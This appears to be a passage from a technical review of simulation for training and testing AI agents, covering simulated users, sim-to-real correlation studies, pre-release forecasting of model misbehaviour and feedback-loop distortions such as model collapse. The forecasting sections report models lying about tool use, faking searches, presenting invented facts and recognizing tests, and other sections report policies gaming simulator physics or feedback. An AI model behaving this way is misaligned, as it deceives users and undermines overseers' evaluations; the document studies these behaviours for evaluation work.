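1. The program writes five to ten personas for a task.
2. A simulated user with each persona talks to the same agent.
3. Code measures 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length, how often the user objects, and how much information comes at the start.
4. The program gets a score for how human these features look and how well the personas cover the range of real users.
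5. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and edits the program.

For the first part of the score, a classifier estimates the probability that a conversation came from a real person instead of the standard simulator. The second part is

coverage = 1 − (a + b) / 2d,

with a minimum of 0. Here a is the average distance from each human conversation to the most similar simulated one, b is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the most similar human one, and d is the average distance between human conversations. If every simulated user were equally angry, b might be small, but a would be large because most people are not angry.

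The method uses real data only to compute this score. For the retail and airline tasks, the data were 495 conversations with real people. The search turned general traits such as "terse" into specific habits, such as leaving out the order number at first or answering only one question at a time. The resulting personas included a distracted commuter and a customer worried about privacy. When the search started from polite, trusting and patient users, it still produced a similarly human-like mix, which suggests that the difficult behaviour came from the data rather than the researchers' expectations.

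Sixteen annotators read 87 retail conversations and took these simulated users for humans in 80.4% of judgments, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

A second data set shows that the classifier's score can be misleading. RealUserSim (2026) contains 600 real conversations between 460 people and a chatbot, covering 72 subject areas. Each comes with a description of the person's problem, which a simulated user can try to solve. After the search, the classifier gave the simulated users an average probability of 0.990 of being human, slightly more than the 0.989 it gave real people. But the search had largely learned to raise this score without making the simulated users behave like people. On a separate measure of similarity to human behaviour, which the search did not optimize, they scored only 49.7%, compared with 81.4% for real people and 37.3% for the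 standard simulator. The way they asked for clarification was no closer to people's than before.

### What training with difficult users changed

To test whether the personas improve training, the developers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-4-31B on successful retail and airline conversations. One copy was trained only on conversations with the standard simulated user, and the other on a mixture of conversations with standard users and personas. Both copies were trained on the same amount of data for the same number of steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of the personas.

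They first tested both agents on another research group's four kinds of difficult simulated users: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused. The success rate of the agent trained with personas was 17% higher in relative terms on retail tasks and 8% higher on retail and airline tasks together.

Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents, without knowing which was which. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is the only one of these training experiments with real people in the final test.

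| Result | Standard users only | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The reported 23% improvement in task success is relative; the absolute improvement is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were split evenly between the agents, the 95% interval for this difference is about −5 to +19 points. Each person's chats are probably not independent, which would widen the interval. When the agents are compared within each task, the estimate is that the personas doubled the odds of success. The evidence that they reduced unwanted actions, such as changes the customer had not asked for, is somewhat stronger, but that reduction could still be due to chance. Together with the tests on simulated users, these results make it likely that the personas helped, but the size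 of the benefit for real customers is very uncertain.

The participants were also acting out invented cases. The interface gave them the facts bit by bit, and a language model suggested what they might say next. A real customer about to lose the price of a flight may be less patient. Training on live use, as the coding-tool company Cursor does, avoids this problem, but customers have to deal with the agent's mistakes while it learns.

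## Tests of simulator forecasts against real outcomes

Most of the language agents above learned in one simulator and had their final test in another. Testers need a paired test to find out whether simulated scores carry over to reality, in which they run the same policies on the same tasks in the simulator and in the real world and compare the results.

### Correlation and calibration

Testers can compare the scores themselves, the ranking of the policies, or the effect of a change such as dimmer lighting. A simulator can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another, as in this invented example:

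| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 65% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 85% | 50% |

Simulator 1's scores have a correlation of 1 with the real scores because they rise in a straight line with them, but they are 15 to 45 points too high. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is good enough. If the requirement were a success rate of 80%, policy D would pass in simulation but succeed only 70% of the time on the real task.

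Simulator 2 is better calibrated, meaning that its scores are closer to the real values. Each score is off by 20 points, compared with an average of 30 for Simulator 1, and the errors cancel out across the four policies. But its scores have a correlation of only 0.6 with the real values, and it ranks policy C above policy D.

Developers training agents in a simulator need it to rank candidate policies correctly so they can choose between them. They need its forecasts to be well calibrated to decide whether to deploy the best one. To find useful edge cases, they also need policies to fail in the same situations in the simulator as in reality.

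### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging a simulator by how well a set of policies' simulated scores correlate with their real ones. The team filled a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Nine policies steered a small wheeled robot between the same points in the real room and in the simulator, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

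The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. One cause was that some policies exploited the way the simulator handled collisions. The simulated robot slid along obstacles it hit, while the real robot stopped, and these policies had learned to cut corners by sliding.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of two simulator settings, whether sliding was on and how much random error was added to the robot's movements. They chose the combination whose scores correlated best with the real ones. Without sliding, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The simulated average of this second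 score also moved closer to the real average of 0.57, going from 0.67 to 0.52.

Kadian and colleagues fitted their simulator to the policies' final scores, whereas the recalibration methods described earlier fit a simulator to recorded movements. The best setting had no random movement error, although their model of that error came from measurements of this type of robot. They suspect that the model did not match the conditions in their laboratory.

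The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high for new policies or rooms, because the researchers used the same real runs to choose the settings and to evaluate them. With only nine policies, the 95% interval also runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The correlation was also sensitive to scan quality, and fell by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles in the 3D model.

### Ranking robot policies in three simulators

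Newer studies test policies that handle objects. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators, REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER, using five vision-language-action models and up to nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the wording of the instructions, the table layout and the objects. For each type of change, they ranked the policies in simulation and on a real robot.

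REALM had the highest average rank correlation with real results, at 0.70, followed by VLA-Arena at 0.575 and SIMPLER at 0.40. The correlations varied widely with the type of change being tested. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting or image quality changed.

These results are too uncertain to establish which simulator is best. With five policies, a random ranking has a 12% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.7 or more. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy made only five real attempts per task and type of change. For each type of change, that is about 45 attempts per policy over the nine tasks, enough to measure a success rate to within about 15 percentage points. Some of the apparent ranking errors may therefore be errors in the real ranking.

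Another measure accounts for how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. The result was 3 percentage points for REALM and 13 for SIMPLER. REALM mostly misordered policies that performed about equally well on the real robot.

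The study also tested whether the same changes cause trouble in both worlds. It defines a policy's sensitivity to a change as

(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate),

where the best and worst are taken over all types of change. The most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. The table shows averages over the five policies.

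| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |

A developer who used VLA-Arena to choose edge cases would train the agent on new layouts, even though unfamiliar objects cause more failures on the real robot. REALM ranks the four changes in the right order, but the scoring formula removes the size of the effect. If unfamiliar objects lowered success by 5 points in simulation and 50 in reality, they would still score 1 in both.

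Letting the policies practise briefly in REALM before the test improved its forecasts, raising the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, even though some policies became worse at some simulated tasks. A policy trained mostly on real images may fail in a simulator because the simulator looks unfamiliar, and a little practice removes this cause of failure. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement. With 20, the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no practice, perhaps because the policies had memorized the tasks and were ignoring the instructions. Confirming the best amount of practice would require new real runs, as with Habitat's settings.

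### High correlations and what they cover

In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the robotics company X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on five general manipulation tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket. When the company added three tasks that need more precision, the correlation fell to 0.74. For a score that gives credit for partial progress, the correlation was 0.99 on the five tasks and 0.84 on all eight.

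The comparison covers a single policy, with one point per task. The correlation therefore shows that tasks that are hard for this policy in reality tend to be hard for it in simulation. It doesn't show whether policies that do better in reality also do better in simulation, which Kadian and colleagues measured. With eight tasks, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.1 to 0.95.

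Results on individual tasks show more of the simulator's errors. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. After a failed attempt, the legs of the simulated glasses could fold up, a situation the policy had never seen. The success rates were closer when the policy put a spoon in a bowl, at 100% in real attempts and 80% in simulation, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while in one simulated run it needed ten. The company saw such repeated attempts in nearly every simulated run.

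The company had already tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements to within millimetres. The remaining problems seem to arise mainly when the gripper touches something, and a test of how well the arm follows a path would not detect them.

Learned simulators can also produce useful rankings of policies. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built video world models of a two-armed robot from about 600 recordings per task. They trained four types of policy on real data and tested finished and half-trained versions from 20 starting positions per task, both in the world model and on the robot. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly in all four tasks, which included pushing a block and threading a rope through clips. In three tasks, the simulated scores tended to be slightly higher than the real ones.

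The test conditions made a high correlation more likely. Half-trained policies are often much worse than finished ones, which makes them easy to rank. The starting positions also resembled those in the world model's training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

Unlike the policies that slid along Habitat's walls, the policies in these three studies had not learned by trial and error in the simulator under test, so they had little opportunity to discover its errors. A training loop gives policies this opportunity, and those of Jiang and colleagues seem to have taken it. A high correlation before such training may not hold afterward, so developers would have to repeat the paired test with the newly trained policies.

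### Driving simulators: likeness to logs and paired drives

The best-known public test of simulated traffic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, began in 2023. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 possible eight-second continuations. The score measures how well these continuations match what the real road users did, including their speeds, distances from one another, and whether they collided or left the road.

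As a simplified example, suppose a recorded car was travelling at about 10 m/s at a certain moment. If it has roughly this speed in 8 of the simulator's 32 continuations, the estimated probability of the real outcome is 8/32, or 0.25. If none comes close, the estimate is near zero. The challenge combines many such probabilities into one realism score. Simulators score well if their range of outcomes resembles the range in real traffic.

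This test compares simulation with logs and is not a paired test, because it does not run the same driving policy in the simulator and on real roads. Simulated drivers could match the logs and still react unrealistically to a policy that drives differently from the recorded car. Rare events also have little effect on an average over ordinary scenes.

In 2025 Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, reported that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on a comparison of how its driving software behaved in real drives and in digital copies of the same situations. This comparison tests the sim-to-real gap more directly than measuring how closely a simulation resembles logs, because the same software controls the truck in both cases.

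A single percentage leaves out how the errors are distributed. If a simulator were 100% realistic in 99% of situations and 70% realistic in the other 1%, its average would also be 99.7%, and that 1% might include all the emergency braking. The figure also comes from one company's software, so it can't be used to tell whether the simulator would rank different policies correctly. A list of the largest mismatches would be more useful for recalibration than the average.

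### Simulated customers compared with people

For language agents, a paired test can replace the simulated user with a person and leave everything else the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline and retail benchmark τ²-Bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

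The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did by giving more information at the start and staying polite when the agent made mistakes. People kept 29% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a participant answered a request for identification with just a name and a postcode, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and added, unprompted, that it couldn't remember the order number. The conversation with GPT-4o took three turns, and the one with the participant took eight.

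Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare the users' behaviour: their style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulation and rate H among people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, while people used them in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The other two parts of the index compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulated users, at 76.0. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so differences between people explain little of the gap between simulated users and people.

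Simulation does better on the part of the index that compares success rates. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o's communication style scored 31.5, compared with 87.4 for people. A simulated user can therefore give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds while writing very differently from a real customer. The difference in writing matters more in training than in testing, because an agent in training adapts to the messages it receives.

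Making one behaviour more realistic can make others less so. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Persona Policies avoids some of the guesswork in such instructions by fitting its personas to real conversations.

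The study also compared participants' judgments with those of τ-bench's automatic critic, which checks the final state of the database. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the critic had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it had marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, since the critic may mark an acceptable solution as a failure and participants cannot see whether the agent actually changed the booking.

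Some of the difference in success rates may come from the experiment itself, because the participants were acting from a script, and a person who forgets a detail can cause a failure that a language model following the script closely would not. All the human conversations were with the same agent, so the study can't show whether simulated users rank different agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

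### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids simulated users by reusing real messages. It is a way to test a new model before release, not to train it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random conversation with an earlier model and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
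2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.
4. Treat the share of replies with each behaviour as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates.

The method covers one reply at a time, so it can't show how people would respond to the new model. It also uses the same checking model in steps 3 and 5. If that model misses a behaviour, both rates will be too low, and the forecast may still look accurate.

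The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the latest of these models, they improved the simulation after the release but finalised their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

The first test was whether the method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. The baseline was OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among behaviours that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the baseline predicted 7.

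Three of the five cases where only the simulation was right involved support for extremism. The challenging prompts had produced no such replies from either model, so they could not indicate a change. Only 4 of the 13 changes concerned GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the baseline predicted two. The simulation's lead shrinks when smaller changes are included, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 against 16 for the baseline. The smaller lead matters because developers don't know before a release which changes will be large.

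Forecasting the exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over three releases. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). They were closer to the real rates than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer for 8.

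The table shows four of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became more common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

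### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment is unrealistic or because people's conversations have changed since the recordings. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an additional simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own deployment. Let F be the original forecast, G the rate in this additional simulation and R the real rate. Then

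F / R = (F / G) × (G / R).

F and G differ only in the conversations, so F/G measures the effect of using old conversations. G and R differ in the environment, which includes the tools and the software that runs the model. Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect differences between the simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed these differences.

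Developers of other simulators could use the same check. They could run the currently deployed policy in the simulator on situations from that policy's logs, which would reveal errors in the simulated environment before a new policy complicates the comparison.

Forecasts are also more accurate when they use recent conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to give outside researchers a rough idea of which behaviours are common.

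### Simulated tools and tests that models recognize

The environment is hardest to reproduce when an agent uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using a sample of about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent.

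To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4-based model, acting as a judge, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. They then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

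This shows that the simulation could fool this judge. The judge was based on the same model that generated the tool replies, so it may have missed that model's typical errors. The recorded session is also less helpful when the new agent's approach is very different from the old one's. In a further check, simulations of GPT-5.4's own coding sessions showed rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

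Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast too favourable. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100% of the cases in traditional evaluations. It seemed to recognize most of the traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

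To see whether the model recognized tests without being asked, the researchers also measured how often its written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. This happened in 26.8% of cases in evaluations designed to detect scheming, compared with 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones.

OpenAI says deployment simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as importance sampling does in driving simulators. But if a failure depends on a new ability or tool, the old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it.

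## How the loop can distort its own data

Feedback distortion is any bias in the data or scores that comes from the loop's own earlier outputs. A forecast made from old conversations can miss whatever those conversations lack, and in a training loop those gaps depend on what the loop did earlier. The agent's choices determine which situations are logged, the critic determines which logged situations engineers look at, and people may change their behaviour once they drive near the agent or chat with it.

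The loop can distort its data in four ways: the data may be selective, the simulator may be trained on simulated data, people may react to the agent, and the agent may learn to game its feedback. Researchers have seen agents game their feedback in simulators and in at least one loop with a real robot. The evidence for the other three problems comes mostly from simpler settings.

### Selection by the critic

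Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 drives a month, during which cars brake for no reason 100 times and pass a cyclist too closely 100 times. The critic flags 90% of the needless braking but only 10% of the close passes. Engineers fix what the critic flags, so they cut needless braking by 90% and close passes by 10%.

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures before the repair | 100 | 100 | 200 |
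| Flagged before the repair | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True failures after the repair | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Flagged after the repair | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Flagged failures fall by 82%, but true failures fall by only 50%. The critic now finds 18% of all failures, down from 50%, although nobody has changed it. It also flags the same number of failures of each type, so the two types look equally common even though type B is nine times as frequent.

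*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows where such selection can lead, using a model with one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record there, and adds any new crime to that area's record. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area's share of the visits tends towards 100%. If the rates are equal, the shares settle at random values that depend on the initial records.

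In a simulation with data from Oakland, one of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the patrols drifted towards going there every day. Crimes that residents report do not depend on where patrols go, so including them reduces the error. If reported crimes count as much as crimes found on patrol, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the area a final share of about 60%.

A developer who searches for edge cases mainly near earlier failures could start a similar spiral. However, the model assumes that patrols do not reduce crime, whereas repairs reduce failures, so the search should eventually move elsewhere.

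Guo and colleagues ran a full loop with a real robot, and their first world model also predicted too many successes because its data was selective. But people had caused that bias by recording mostly successful attempts, and the loop's own data then helped correct it.

### Weighting and random audits

Ensign and colleagues correct the patrol records by discarding some of them. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, their method drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other area. In their simulations, the patrol shares then settled around the correct values. A related method from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps every record but divides it by the probability of collecting it. Applied to the 18 flagged failures above, it gives

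9 / 0.9 + 9 / 0.1 = 10 + 90 = 100,

which is the true number.

This calculation requires the critic's detection rates, which cannot be estimated from the flags alone. In a random audit, people examine a random sample of drives, including drives that the critic did not flag. After the repair, 82 failures remain among the 9,982 unflagged drives, so a random 1,000 of these would contain about eight. Finding eight would give an estimate of 80 unflagged failures and 98 in total. The 95% interval for the total is wide, roughly 50 to 175, but it excludes 18, the estimate from flags alone. Nearly all the failures found in the audit would be of type B, so the engineers would know what to repair next.

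The auditors must not share the critic's blind spots, so a second model trained on the same data would be a poor choice. A uniform sample of drives would usually miss failures as rare as crashes, so developers need importance sampling that gives every drive a known, nonzero chance of selection.

Audits cannot correct the selection that happens before recording. If the fleet never drives in snow, audits do not lower the coverage constant for a policy that must drive in snow.

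### Simulators trained on simulated data

A world model can generate far more scenes than a fleet can record, so developers may want to train the next world model on generated scenes. Suppose one real scene in 10,000 contains a wrong-way driver, and the first model reproduces this rate exactly. The chance that 10,000 generated scenes contain no wrong-way driver is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those scenes has no example of a wrong-way driver to learn from, and neither do later models trained the same way.

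Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this degradation model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and later the outputs become more alike. Errors can come from chance gaps in the sample, a model too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. They prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero.

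Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the one before. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34, but later generations trained without that text lost part of this gain. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real text.

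Later generations of the model produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. A simulator that degraded in this way could omit dangers that exist in the real world and include others that could never occur there.

### Keeping the real data

In most of these experiments, new data replaced old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data, including the original set. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on test stories rose with each generation when data was replaced, but stayed the same or fell when it accumulated. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, they tried replacing the old data with a synthetic set as large as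 the accumulated one. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

For linear models, accumulating data provably keeps the error bounded. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first. If the new data is added to the earlier data instead, generation i adds 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

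The result for images is less reassuring. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when they added generated images to the existing data instead of replacing it. The generated faces still varied in major features but seemed to lose details such as glasses. The details that matter most in a driving simulator may be just as uncommon, so they could be lost too.

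Keeping the real data can also fail to prevent model collapse if a biased critic chooses which synthetic data to add. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study a critic that keeps the samples closest to a preferred example, as a hospital that knows only its own patients might. They prove that, for normally distributed data, the variance of the accumulated pool falls to zero even though nobody deletes the real data.

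The reason is dilution. Suppose the average stays the same, selection halves the variance of each new batch, and each batch is as large as the original data. The pool's variance is then 75% of the original after one round, 34% after ten and 11% after a hundred. Without selection, a result from Kazdan and colleagues (2025), which Qiao and colleagues restate, implies that a pool growing by 200 samples per round keeps about 99% of its variance on average.

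Their remedy is to have the critic compare new samples with an approximation of several institutions' combined data, which the institutions compute jointly without sharing their records. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of diversity. A critic fitted to dry roads might discard good scenes of wet ones, so a driving company could similarly check its generated scenes against other fleets' data.

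Other recent work also suggests that outside information matters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that loops with some real data remain safe only while the synthetic share stays below a task-dependent limit. It also warns that settings that favour a model's most likely outputs remove rare events. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), the results of compiling or running generated code track its correctness, while a model's review of its own code does not. For a simulator, the corresponding check is a comparison with real outcomes.

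*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a loop more like a fleet's, in which each round mixes a fixed share of fresh real data with the current model's output. It assumes that the training samples are not labelled as real or generated. Simulator developers have an advantage because they can label every record that came from a real sensor.

We can still only infer from these experiments how much model collapse affects simulator loops. Guo and colleagues avoided the main danger by refitting their world model to real rollouts and continuing to train on the original robot recordings. DreamGym comes closer to recycling its own data, because its simulator looks up trajectories it generated earlier, but its developers did not measure whether rare events disappeared over many rounds.

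### When people respond to the agent

Even a complete and accurate log can mislead developers if deploying the next policy changes what people do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

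Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that arise when a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. The best model minimizes the performative risk

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

Here θ appears twice, because it affects both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining instead takes the data from the last model as given:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

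A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

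Without this condition, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and is wrong every time. The proof also requires the loss to curve upwards by at least γ everywhere. A neural network's loss generally doesn't, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a real simulator loop will settle.

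### Why the stable policy need not be the best

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θx. The actual chance is ½ + (μ + εθ)x, so it moves a little towards the prediction. With μ and ε both at 0.2, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the average squared error is 0.1875.

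The best value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333, with an error of 0.1833. This larger value overstates the coin's bias, but it also moves the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. Retraining cannot find this value because each round treats the coin's behaviour as fixed. In general, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two models are close if people react only weakly.

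A driving policy might similarly settle on braking early for every car that cuts in. Its logs would contain many close cut-ins, for which early braking would be the right response. A slightly firmer policy might lead to fewer close cut-ins, but those logs would not show this.

An agent's policy can change both what happens after each action and how much reward the action brings. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier retraining methods for this problem aim only for a stable policy, which may not be the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that a single stable model can be impossible to find, and considers random mixtures of models instead. In the alternating example, a developer could use a prediction just below ½ half the time and one just above ½ the other half. Both outcomes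 would then be equally common, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on that data. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the study of such mixtures to agents and finds that stability for agents differs fundamentally from stability in ordinary prediction.

### Drivers around automated cars

Recordings from real roads suggest that people do treat automated cars differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of Waymo's cars and 9.57 m in front of the others. Speed explains little of the difference, since the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 m among target vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

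A shorter gap is not always more dangerous, and here the gap was usually growing because the vehicle cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than Waymo's car. Gaps below 5 m were also less common in front of Waymo's cars than in front of other vehicles (9.1% compared with 14.4%). Drivers' attitude to automation may explain only part of the difference, because Waymo's cars may also use different lanes and keep different distances than the vehicles around them do.

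Other findings support this. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes research in which people left shorter and less variable time gaps behind automated vehicles than behind human drivers. It also reviews a field experiment in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could see that the vehicle ahead was automated, which suggests that recognizing the vehicle matters as well as how it moves.

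Alhuraish and colleagues recommend fitting simulated drivers' reactions to automated cars separately, because common traffic simulators use data from human drivers only. This would correct the current difference, but the new data would still describe reactions to policies already on the road. Small changes between policies help because they can shift the data only slightly if ε is small. The study covers one set of recordings, so it can't show whether drivers adapted further as Waymo updated its cars, or whether retraining on their behaviour led to a worse policy.

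### Training on simulated approval

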